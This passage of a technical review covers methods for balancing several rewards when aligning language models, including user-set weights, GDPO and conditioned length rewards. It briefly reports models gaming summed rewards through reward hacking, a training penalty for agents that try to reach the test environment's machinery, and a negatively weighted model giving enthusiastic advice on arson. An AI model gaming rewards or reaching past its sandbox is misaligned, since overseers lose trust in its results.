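| Rewarded soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% |

The preference vectors made the model more helpful and less likely to refuse, but less harmless. Human judges also rated it more helpful and less harmless.

The lower refusal rate probably comes from the training method rather than the vectors. Liang and colleagues trained their networks with direct preference optimisation, while the rewarded soup used PPO. When they built preference vectors with PPO, the refusal rate rose to 69.8%, far above the soup's.

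Adding every vector in full also doesn't stop them from interfering with each other. On Llama 3.2 3B, Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and emotionally supportive counselling to the original two. Combining all four improved every quality over the starting model, but compared with using only the original two, helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67. Adding the counselling vector without the honesty vector lowered honesty from −1.17 to −1.86, below the starting model's −1.58. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully resolve conflicts between preferences. A user who asks for more emotional support could therefore get a less honest model without changing any honesty setting.

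## Letting users choose the weights

Changing the balance between rewards after training takes little computation when it is done by averaging or adding parameters, so a developer can leave the choice to each user. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, argue for this because a single reward learned from everybody's judgements reflects an "average user". In their example, two of three people prefer one answer, and the third, who likes brevity, prefers another. The reward model learns the majority's ranking, so the third person always gets the answer they like less.

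Training a separate model for each user would cost far too much. Researchers have found several ways to avoid this, and the user's weights mean something different in each.

### MODPO: one model per weighting

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids training a separate reward model by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy to solve for the reward. A response's reward equals β × log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Any policy therefore implies a reward for every response, and training adjusts the policy until its implied rewards predict the judges' choices.

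Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended DPO to weighted sums. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), needs an ordinary reward model for every quality except one. With helpfulness and harmlessness, a developer could train a harmlessness model first and then train the policy on helpfulness comparisons. The policy's implied reward now stands for the whole weighted sum. To predict a judgement of helpfulness, the training loss subtracts the harmlessness part and divides by the helpfulness weight:

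implied helpfulness lead of A over B = (βD − w₂ × harmlessness lead of A) / w₁

Here D is the logarithm of the factor by which training multiplies the odds of A against B.

In the example at the start, response A led B by 3 points on helpfulness and trailed by 3 on harmlessness. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and β at 1, the implied helpfulness lead is (D + 0.6)/0.8. Judges prefer A for helpfulness 95% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 3, so training converges to D = 1.8. This equals A's lead under the weighted sum, 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3.

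MODPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on the weighted sum while using about a third as much compute. But every new weighting needs another model, so the method suits a few groups of users better than individuals.

### Weights in the prompt

A single model can serve every weighting if it learns to follow the user's settings as part of the prompt. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) scored the responses in a training set, added the scores to the prompts, and fine-tuned a model to produce each response from its prompt and scores. This took about 10% of the computation needed for reinforcement learning on weighted sums of rewards.

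The prompt contains target scores, so a program has to translate the user's weights into targets. With N rewards, any reward with a weight of at least 1/N gets the highest score in the data as its target. A reward with a smaller weight w gets a target N × w of the way up its range. With two rewards, a weight of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness sets the targets to the top helpfulness score and a harmlessness score halfway up its range. With three rewards weighted 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first two both get their highest scores as targets, so the difference between 0.5 and 0.4 has no effect.

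Targets can also be impossible to meet. Wang and colleagues point out that there may be no summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that is both extremely helpful and extremely short, and that a model asked for one may respond unpredictably. They instead put the weights in the prompt, as a pair of numbers whose squares sum to 1. The pair (0.8, −0.6) rewards helpfulness and penalises verbosity, so an extra point of verbosity is worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.75 points of helpfulness. For each training prompt they sampled five such pairs, generated 16 responses for each pair, kept the one with the highest weighted score and fine-tuned the model on it. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model did better on both helpfulness and verbosity than one trained with ordinary DPO, according to the reward model used in training. When GPT-4 compared their answers, the two models did about equally well.

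Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, trained policies on comparisons between their own responses. At each step, the program draws random weights, writes them into the prompt and has the policy generate two responses. The response with the higher weighted score becomes the preferred one in a DPO update. The researchers tested one small PaLM 2 policy on helpfulness and harmlessness and another on two qualities of summaries, each at 11 weightings. A larger model judged 1,000 responses, and the policies' win rates were 3 to 15% higher than those of the competing methods, including Rewards-in-Context and rewarded soups. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a model trained to take the weights as percentages in a sentence at the start of the prompt.

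### Personalised soups

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lets users pick one named option from each of three pairs: an answer for a schoolchild or a specialist, a concise or thorough one, and a friendly or unfriendly one. The researchers trained one network for each of the six options and averaged the parameters of the three that matched a user's choices, which covers all eight combinations.

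As with any rewarded soup, the number of networks grows with the number of options, not the number of combinations. Jang and colleagues also trained a single model on all eight combinations, with the chosen options written in the prompt. Against this model, the soups won 53% of the decided comparisons when GPT-4 judged and 44% when humans judged. The soups won 62.5% of the human comparisons against the original model, which was given the same written instructions but no further training, so prompting alone did not work as well.

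### Combining next-token probabilities

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, also train one policy per reward, but combine the policies' predictions instead of their parameters. The method rests on a short derivation. If every policy has reached its optimum with the same reference model and the same β, then for reward i

πᵢ(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(rᵢ(y)/β) / Zᵢ

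Raise each policy's probability to the power of the user's weight wᵢ and multiply the results:

1. The reference probabilities combine into π_ref(y) raised to the power w₁ + … + wₖ. If the weights add up to 1, this is just π_ref(y).
2. The exponentials combine into exp((w₁r₁(y) + … + wₖrₖ(y))/β), which is exp(R(y)/β).
3. The Zᵢ terms are the same for every response, so rescaling the product to add up to 1 removes them.

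The combined policy is the optimal policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose β is 1, the reference model gives A and B equally often, the helpfulness policy gives A 95% of the time, and the harmlessness policy gives A 5% of the time. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the combined odds of A are about 20^0.75 × 0.05^0.25, or 4.5 to 1, the same as if a developer had trained on that weighted sum.

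The shared β matters because if one policy were trained with half the β of the other, its reward would get twice the weight the user chose.

The derivation applies to whole responses, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Shi and colleagues therefore multiply the next-token probabilities, which is only an approximation. For example, two policies might both be likely to begin with "Well", after which one answers and the other refuses. Multiplying next-token probabilities would favor "Well", even though every continuation is unlikely under one policy or the other. The researchers acknowledge that the approximation could lower quality.

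In tests on Llama 2 7B with equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, combined decoding earned 12.8% more reward than averaging parameters. It did worse than retraining on the weighted sum when the rewards were harmlessness and humour, and it has to run every policy for every token. *MATO* (2026) starts from the user's weights and, as the model writes, raises the weight of any preference that the response so far satisfies poorly. A separate setting limits how far the weights can move.

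### A few models for many users

Kim and colleagues ask how many policies a provider needs if each user gets the closest one. Their algorithm, PALM, lays out a grid of weightings, trains policies only where the existing ones might fall short, and then removes redundant policies.

An upper bound can often rule out a large gap between a policy's score and the best achievable score without any training. For a single policy, the weighted score is linear in the weights, so the best achievable score midway between two weight settings is at most the average of the best scores at those settings. If the best scores are 4 at weights (1, 0) and 2 at (0, 1), no policy can score above 3 at (0.5, 0.5). A policy that already scores 2.9 there is within 0.1 of the best.

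Across four tasks, the largest portfolios contained three to six policies. For one set of four rewards, the grid had 14,911 weightings, and PALM produced a portfolio of five policies with 11 or 12 training runs. The portfolios generally came closer to the best score for every weighting than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced weights. But PALM's guarantee, like the one for rewarded soups, covers only users whose preferences can be expressed as a weighted sum of the rewards.

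A portfolio can also serve as a menu. Users who can't state their weights can read sample answers and pick a model.

### What a slider asks of its user

Suppose a user sets helpfulness to 0.75 and harmlessness to 0.25. The effect depends on the method behind the slider.

| Method | What the setting does |
|---|---|
| MODPO | Selects a policy trained to give a point of helpfulness three times the weight of a point of harmlessness |
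| Rewards-in-Context | Requests the top helpfulness score and a harmlessness score halfway up the range |
| Parameter averaging | Takes three quarters of each parameter from the helpfulness network and one quarter from the harmlessness network |
| Combined decoding | Raises the two policies' next-token probabilities to the powers 0.75 and 0.25 |

Even in the simplest case, the user has to decide how many points of one reward are worth a point of another. These points measure predicted agreement among judges, and few people could say how many log-odds of harmlessness they would give up for a more useful answer.

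The rate also has to suit every prompt, a constraint that ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights were meant to remove. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) proves that a fixed weighting causes a loss at least proportional to the average squared distance between its weights and the best weights for each prompt. More training can't remove this loss. The paper's solution, like ArmoRM's, is a network that chooses the weights for each prompt, which again takes the choice away from the user.

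Little direct evidence exists on how well people set reward weights for language models, but studies of similar controls suggest they would find it hard. *VeriPlan* (2025) gave users of a planning assistant sliders for how strictly it should follow each of their rules. Participants valued the flexibility, and one set two rules to 100% to protect patients, but four were unsure how a given percentage affected the plan. *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025), a paper on interface layout, notes that people often find the values of such objectives hard to interpret. Its system infers the weights from how users rearrange the screen.

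Comparisons can do the same job for text. If a user prefers response A to response B, and A scores 3 points higher on helpfulness but 3 points lower on harmlessness, their helpfulness weight must be above 0.5. If they refuse to give up 2 points of harmlessness for 1 of helpfulness, the weight must be below about 0.67. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tried this on the recorded choices of 80 evaluators, with at most four comparisons each. For 78 of them, at least one set of weights fitted all their answers. This is weak evidence that people think in weighted sums, because so few answers are unlikely to contradict one another. The paper also warns that weights found this way need checking against the person's other choices.

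Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, suggest a way to avoid stating weights. In their example, a response is a number between 0 and 1, and one reward is highest at 0 while the other is highest at 1. Training on equal weights produces 0.5 every time, which scores 0.75 on both rewards. They train the model to keep its responses varied, so that someone who sees several can pick one near 0 or 1 that scores almost 1 on the reward they care about.

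### Whether behaviour changes smoothly

A slider is easier to learn if small movements have small effects. Under the optimal policy's formula, they can have large effects when β is small. In the two-response example, with β at 1, moving the helpfulness weight from 0 to 1 raises the share of A gradually from 5% to 95%. With β at 0.1, the same rise happens between weights of 0.45 and 0.55, and moving the slider outside that range has almost no effect.

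In experiments, changing the weights has had both predictable and irregular effects. In *Beyond Compromise* (2026), the distribution of rewards shifted clearly in the intended direction as the weights moved from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1). *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) tested two other algorithms that used weighted sums to align a language model and found their response to different preferences "highly irregular". Averages over many prompts can also hide jumps. When Kim and colleagues asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, they got nearly the same answer at (0.5, 0.5) as at (0, 1), but a distinct one at about (0.7, 0.3).

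The sampling of weights during training also matters. When Gupta and colleagues drew mostly extreme weights, their policy could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. For summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights made the policy write much the same summary at any setting. They conclude that weights can guide the outcome "but not guarantee" it.

Equal weights can perform worse than any of the models being combined. Shi and colleagues combined a coding model, which scored 41.7% on a programming test, with two general models, which scored 26.2% and 27.4%. The combination scored 22.0% with equal weights and 45.1% with a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, which is better than the coding model alone.

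Moving one control can also change qualities the user wanted to keep. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) asked language models to change properties of a text, such as reading difficulty and formality. Every model had severe side effects on other properties, and giving the request on a scale from 1 to 10 helped only slightly. Sample outputs could at least show users what a setting produces. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) gives examples for its "playful" slider, ranging from a textbook definition of a language model to "a chatbot with a PhD".

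### Whether reward models follow stated values

Users could describe their values in words and leave a reward model to apply them. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can do this. It combines 18 sets of answers from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with 16 sets of style preferences to create 288 artificial users. For each of 165,888 pairs of responses, a reward model is given a user's profile and has to choose the response that the user would prefer.

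Without a profile, the best of six models chose correctly 42% of the time. With the full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, it reached about 75%. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%, although the researchers had kept only conversations that a strong model judged perfectly under those conditions. The models' main difficulty was therefore finding the relevant statements in a long profile.

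When one response matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, all six models chose the style match more often, by about 33 percentage points on average. A religious user who likes short answers could get a short answer that disregards their faith. The test uses only synthetic conversations and choices between two responses, so it may overstate how well these models would serve real people.

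### Who should set the weights

The strongest reason to let users choose the weights is that people reasonably disagree about things like how much detail an answer should give, so any fixed weighting will disappoint some of them. Showing users the weights also lets them criticize the trade-offs. Users can't see weights buried in a training run, but if they can see that brevity counts for more than completeness, they know why an answer left something out.

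This argument is much weaker when the user's choice of weights can harm other people. Gupta and colleagues asked several models how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller, which could harm a bank and customers who had no say in the weights. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, their own policy advised against it and listed the risks. A competing model recommended a fake CV with invented skills. With the weights reversed, it refused.

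User choice doesn't remove the developer's biases either. The six reward models that Ghate and colleagues tested leaned towards secular values, and most of them gave long answers higher scores. Changing a weight only changes how much a biased score counts, so training on these scores could entrench the bias whatever weights users choose. Ghate and colleagues also warn that the techniques that adapt a model to a user's values could be used to push people towards an ideology, and they say that collecting value profiles requires consent and a way to delete them.

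Developers already set limits when they choose the rewards and the range of weights. Wang and colleagues trained only on settings between pure helpfulness and helpfulness with an equally weighted penalty for verbosity, and Gupta and colleagues allowed no negative weights. Shi and colleagues show why excluding negative weights matters. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, their average harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the combined model gave enthusiastic advice on burning down one's parents' house. This happened even though nobody had trained a harmful model, because the harmlessness policy contained enough information about harm for a negative weight to reverse it.

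It is reasonable to let users set the weights on qualities that mainly affect themselves, such as length, tone and reading level. They should not be able to turn down protection against serious harm to others, and accuracy deserves similar treatment because people pass on what they read. Only developers can build these limits into a hosted model, but they have a commercial interest in the result, which is a reason to give legislators and outside reviewers a say in the most serious cases.

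A minimum weight would enforce these limits poorly, because in a weighted sum enough extra helpfulness can still offset any harm. A conditioned reward or a cap on how often harm occurs protects others better, as long as users can't change it. Neither helps once a developer has released the separate policies for download, because anyone can then combine them with any weights.

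## GDPO: when changing a weight does not change the priority

Letting users or developers set weights is useful only if changing a weight changes what the model does. It often does not in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Developers commonly train these models on a sum of simple rewards for a correct answer, a proper format and a reasonable length. In January 2026, NVIDIA researchers reported that halving the weight on length barely changed how often such a model exceeded its length limit.

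### How GRPO uses a summed reward

In a well-known example described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek added two rewards with equal weights. Programs gave one reward for a correct answer to a mathematics or coding question and the other for putting the reasoning between the required tags. For the final version, DeepSeek added a third reward, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language, because an earlier version had mixed English and Chinese. This reward slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read.

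DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm that Girgis and colleagues later combined with adjusting penalties. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and GRPO turned each answer's reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

When R is a sum of several rewards, GRPO uses only the total. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that this discards useful information. In their example, the policy writes two answers to a question, and each answer can earn one point for each of two aims. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and the standard deviation both double and the advantages stay the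 same, so an answer that meets both aims gets no more reinforcement than one that meets a single aim.

The example exaggerates the problem, because with only two answers the advantages can show which one is better but not by how much. In a group of three with totals of 0, 1 and 2, the advantages are −1, 0 and 1, so the answer that meets both aims gets a larger advantage than the one that meets only one. But GRPO always loses the size of the differences on one question relative to those on another.

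### Normalising each reward first

Liu and colleagues' remedy is GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation). It has three steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the nominal weights and add them.
3. Normalise these sums over the whole batch of questions, so that advantages don't grow as developers add rewards.

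Before the last step, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41, because the better answer gets an advantage of 0.71 on each aim.

*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GDPO can also separate answers that have the same total, which GRPO never does. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three answers that each score 1 in total, the first two for one aim and the third for the other. They write that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the advantages are all zero. Each answer earns exactly one of the two rewards, so the two sets of normalised scores are opposites and cancel out. GDPO can treat equal totals differently only if the totals vary within the group.

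### A different effective weight for every question

Whether separating equal totals is an improvement depends on what the developer meant by the weights. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that GRPO preserves the rewards' relative weights within a question, because it divides every reward by the same number. Under GDPO, as with Sparrow's running normalisation, each reward's effective weight is its nominal weight divided by its spread. But GDPO measures that spread among the answers to a single question, so the effective weights change from one question to the next.

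If a reward is 1 for a share p of the answers and 0 for the rest, its standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose correctness and brevity both have a nominal weight of 1, and the policy writes 16 answers to each of two questions.

| Question | Correct answers | Answers within the length limit | Effective weight on correctness | Effective weight on brevity |
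|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to answer briefly | 8 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Hard to answer correctly | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

Under GRPO, a correct answer that is too long ties with a wrong answer that is short, since each has a total reward of 1. Under GDPO, the wrong answer gets the higher advantage on the question that is easy to answer briefly, and the correct answer gets the higher advantage on the hard one. Restoring the tie would take a brevity weight of about 0.48 for the first question and 2.1 for the second, so no fixed weight can restore it for both.

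GDPO sometimes helps by amplifying a valuable result, such as the only correct answer sampled for a hard question. It also stops a reward from dominating only because its numbers are larger. But it amplifies a rare failure on an easy requirement just as much, and it gives a reward no influence on questions where every answer earns it or none does.

### Does GDPO train better models?

GDPO usually outperformed GRPO in Liu and colleagues' own tests. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, repeating each experiment five times. With GDPO, average accuracy was 32.8% and 80.7% of answers were properly formatted, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. A version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation also gives different advantages to totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2). It reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format.

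After training with GDPO, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters got 29.4% of questions right on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 23.1% after GRPO. The gains were less consistent for the 7-billion-parameter version, which scored slightly higher with GRPO on two of five benchmarks.

Later comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes on a weighted sum of seven rewards. GDPO's average score on four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest. Hu and colleagues' own method had the best average at every size. It keeps the nominal weights and only rescales the whole update for each question, according to how strongly the rewards are correlated, so GDPO's shifting weights may not be necessary for good results. In *OpenVLThinkerV2* (2026),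 which trained a model on images and text, the accuracy reward drifted downwards around step 240 under GDPO but stayed roughly level under GRPO. Both of these comparisons, like Liu and colleagues', come from papers promoting their own methods.

*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) nevertheless used GDPO to train a model that answers questions by searching, and Liu and colleagues released GDPO for three widely used training libraries.

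### Cutting the weight on length

Liu and colleagues tested nominal weights by training DeepSeek-R1-7B with two rewards. A correct answer earned 1 point, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned a length reward. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The table shows the results on AIME.

| Length weight | Accuracy, GRPO | Too long, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GDPO |
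|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, which even fell slightly between 0.75 and 0.5 under both algorithms. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then more than 95% of answers stayed within the length limit, which the original model had exceeded 86% of the time. AIME has only 30 questions and the researchers report no repeated runs, so differences of about a percentage point may be chance. But a developer who halved the weight to prioritize correctness would have seen little change in the length of the answers.

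### Why the easier reward wins

Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since learning to stop before 4,000 tokens is much easier than solving competition problems. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with equal weights, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the format reward, another easy one, typically reached its maximum within about 60 steps in Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project in the same style. Which reward is easy depends on the task, though. In an experiment in *SAW* (2026), correctness levelled off quickly while format was still changing.

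A simple calculation shows why moderate changes in the weight may do nothing. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of solving a problem within the limit and a 50% chance if it reasons for longer. Staying short earns the length reward for certain, so with a length weight of w the expected rewards, before any normalisation, are

- short answer: 0.2 + w
- long answer: 0.5

Reasoning for longer increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. With a weight of 0.5, it must raise that chance by more than 50 percentage points, which happens on few problems. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 therefore leaves the best strategy unchanged on most problems, although it halves the nominal value of brevity. With a weight of 0.25, the long answer in this example has the higher expected reward, 0.5 compared with 0.45.

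GRPO's normalisation can also cancel the length weight, w. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, only their length rewards differ. The differences in total reward and their standard deviation are then both proportional to w, so w drops out of the advantage. A weight of 0.25 therefore pushes the model to shorten its answers to that question exactly as hard as a weight of 1, even though longer reasoning might have helped. GDPO doesn't cancel the weight, but as the table shows, its results were hardly more sensitive to it, so cancellation can't fully explain the low sensitivity.

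Some researchers respond by changing the weights during training. *SAW* adjusts them based on the stage of training, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* reweights rewards by how close they are to their maximum. GDPO is the special case of the latter method without this adjustment.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues had more success changing the reward itself. In their conditioned reward, an answer earns the length reward only if it is both short and correct. The table compares the totals when both weights are 1.

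| Answer | Plain sum | Conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

Only one entry differs, but the model can no longer earn reward for a short, wrong answer. In the earlier example, the expected reward for a short answer becomes 0.2 × (1 + w), which is at most 0.4 for the weights tested, so the long answer earns more at every weight tested. On a problem that the model solves 90% of the time within the limit and 95% of the time beyond it, the short answer still earns more at every weight tested. The conditioned reward therefore favors extra length mainly where it makes a correct answer much more likely. It also no longer pushes the model to shorten its answers when every answer to a question is wrong.

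The table below gives the AIME results with the conditioned reward.

| Length weight | Accuracy, GRPO | Too long, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With GDPO and equal weights, conditioning the reward raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. On MATH, a set of easier problems, that share rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%, which is consistent with the model writing longer answers where the problems require them.

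Liu and colleagues also conclude that the weights now behaved more predictably, since each cut in the length weight made more answers exceed the length limit. This is true under both algorithms, but the increases were much more even with GRPO. With GDPO, nearly all of the increase came when the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, and the next two cuts together added less than a percentage point. GDPO was better on both accuracy and length at every weight, but the length weight was a more useful control for the developer under GRPO.

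Like Llama 2-Chat's switch, the conditioned reward gives up both independence and the constant trade-off rate, since brevity is worth w in a correct answer and nothing in a wrong one. The design is safest when a program can check correctness reliably, as it can for a numerical answer. If a judge model marks a correct answer wrong, the answer loses both rewards. Lv and colleagues found the same brittleness in strict conditions on checklists.

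*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) shows what can happen when a length penalty applies to good and bad answers alike. Its developers trained a recommendation model to generate queries. Training on quality alone raised the quality score from 65.5% to 73.2%, but the median length of the model's reasoning grew from 52 to 62 tokens. With the length penalty added, the median fell to 6 tokens while quality was still 72.8%. Further training reduced the share of answers with written reasoning from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality fell to 64.8%, below the initial 65.5%.

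In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training models on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) likewise recommends making other rewards depend on correctness once a model starts to exploit the sum of the rewards. The book's chapter on GDPO presents the method as an idea that failed.

### What developers disclose

Technical reports from developers of open-weight models show that summed rewards remain in use, often alongside conditions. The developers tend to disclose more about which rewards they use than about how they weight them.

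DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided adding helpfulness and safety rewards together, which earlier systems had struggled with. They assigned each general question to either a helpfulness or a safety dataset and used only the matching reward model. This resembles the tags in Meta's switch, but without the safety threshold. They used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

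For reasoning and agent tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists an outcome reward, a length penalty and a reward for consistent language, but doesn't give their weights. It computes advantages by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling test, the model trained this way never learned the format. DeepSeek's much larger model evidently trained well with this method, so the failure may be specific to the small model or its settings. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also leaves out the division.

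With *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company moved much of the balancing out of the reward. It trained separate specialists, using different length penalties for three modes of reasoning, so a user who wants shorter reasoning picks a mode instead of a weight. It then trained one student model to imitate more than ten teachers by minimising

w₁ × KL(student, teacher 1) + w₂ × KL(student, teacher 2) + …

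The weights typically reflect each teacher's importance. If they add up to 1 and every teacher contributes on every prompt, the ideal student combines the teachers' probabilities with the same formula as Shi and colleagues' decoding method. DeepSeek instead intends the student to follow the mathematics expert on mathematics and the coding expert on code. DeepSeek's report says this avoids the loss of performance that often comes from merging parameters or training on mixed rewards.

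The rules now vary even within NVIDIA's Nemotron family of models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) adds a bonus for answers that are shorter than others to the same prompt, and a further bonus for the shortest one only if its quality is high. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses DeepSeek's rewards for mathematical proofs but gives zero weight to the model's analysis of its own proof.

The Nemotron 3.5 Super paper publishes an unusually explicit condition for tasks that use software tools. The reward is normally c, the share of required criteria that the model meets, less a deduction for prohibited content. If the model causes an unrequested side effect, the reward becomes

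0.25c − 0.25

A run that meets every criterion but causes a side effect gets 0, the same as a run that meets none and causes no side effect. A run in which the model tries to reach the test environment's machinery gets −0.25, whatever else the model achieves.

Developers also disagree about which answers to penalize for length. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, penalizes only successful runs, so as not to discourage exploration that fails. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) also applies its length penalty only to correct answers. In one of the Nemotron 3.5 Super runs, by contrast, a response loses up to 0.25 for running past 32,768 tokens, but only if its reward is no higher than its group's average.

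## Why one objective can fall while the weighted sum rises

GDPO's developers found that halving the weight on length barely changed how long a model's answers were. Training on a weighted sum can also fail in a more basic way, with a reward that has a positive weight falling while the sum keeps rising. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) calls this cross-objective interference. The paper derives a rule for whether each reward rises or falls after a small training step, and compares nine ways of combining rewards.

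### The covariance rule

A small training step follows the formula for the optimal policy, with the current model as the reference model and a very large β. Write s for the combined score and η for 1/β, which is then a small number:

1. The step multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(ηs), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
2. When η is small, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs. After rescaling, each probability changes by a factor of about 1 + η(s − average s).
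3. The average of any reward r therefore changes by about η times the average of r × (s − average s).

The average in the last step is the covariance of r and s, so

change in average r ≈ η × Cov(r, s)

The covariance is positive if answers with a high combined score also tend to score high on r, and negative if they tend to score low. It depends on the answers the model currently gives to each prompt, and the rule averages it over prompts.

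With two rewards and fixed weights,

Cov(r₁, s) = w₁ × Var(r₁) + w₂ × Cov(r₁, r₂)

Suppose r₁ and r₂ each have a variance of 1, their covariance is −0.5, and the weighted sum is s = r₁ + 3r₂. The covariance of r₁ with s is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and that of r₂ is −0.5 + 3 = 2.5. A step changes each reward's average by η times its covariance with s, so with η = 0.01 the average of r₁ falls by 0.005 and that of r₂ rises by 0.025. The average of s therefore rises by 3 × 0.025 − 0.005 = 0.07. A small enough step can't lower the average of s, because the covariance of s with itself is its variance, which is never negative, but a single reward's average can fall because its covariance with s can be negative.

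In this example, r₁ starts to fall once the weight on r₂ is more than twice the weight on r₁. This threshold depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every r₁ score quarters the variance of r₁ but only halves its covariance with r₂, so r₁ would start to fall as soon as r₂ had the larger weight.

Lu and Jiang also work out the case of two possible answers, where p is the probability of one of them:

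Cov(r, s) = p(1 − p) × (difference in r) × (difference in s)

With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, response A from the earlier example has a total of −2 and response B has a total of 1, even though A is 3 points more helpful. If the model gives them equally often, the covariance of helpfulness with the total is 0.25 × 3 × (−3) = −2.25, so helpfulness falls. When A's share has dropped to 5%, the covariance is about −0.43, and helpfulness falls more slowly. With more than two responses, the covariance can change sign as the model changes, so a reward may rise early in training and fall later under the same weights.

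### Nine methods on one mathematics task

Lu and Jiang trained several small open models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with three yes-or-no rewards:

- **Accuracy.** The final answer, which the model must put in a box, is correct.
- **Clarity.** The response has a boxed answer and visible steps, such as numbered items or words like "first" and "then".
- **Brevity.** The response is shorter than the average of all those the model has written in training so far.

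One of the nine methods used equal fixed weights. Four others combined the rewards differently, for example with a multiplier that adjusts during training, as in Safe RLHF. The remaining four worked on the gradients, the directions in which each reward would push the network's parameters.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine methods improved clarity and brevity, but accuracy peaked and then declined. The ninth method never learned the task. With the newer Qwen3-1.7B, seven methods improved all three qualities, the same one failed to learn, and only equal fixed weights lost accuracy. That loss is weak evidence against fixed weights because it comes from a single run and did not occur when the researchers switched to GRPO on Qwen3.

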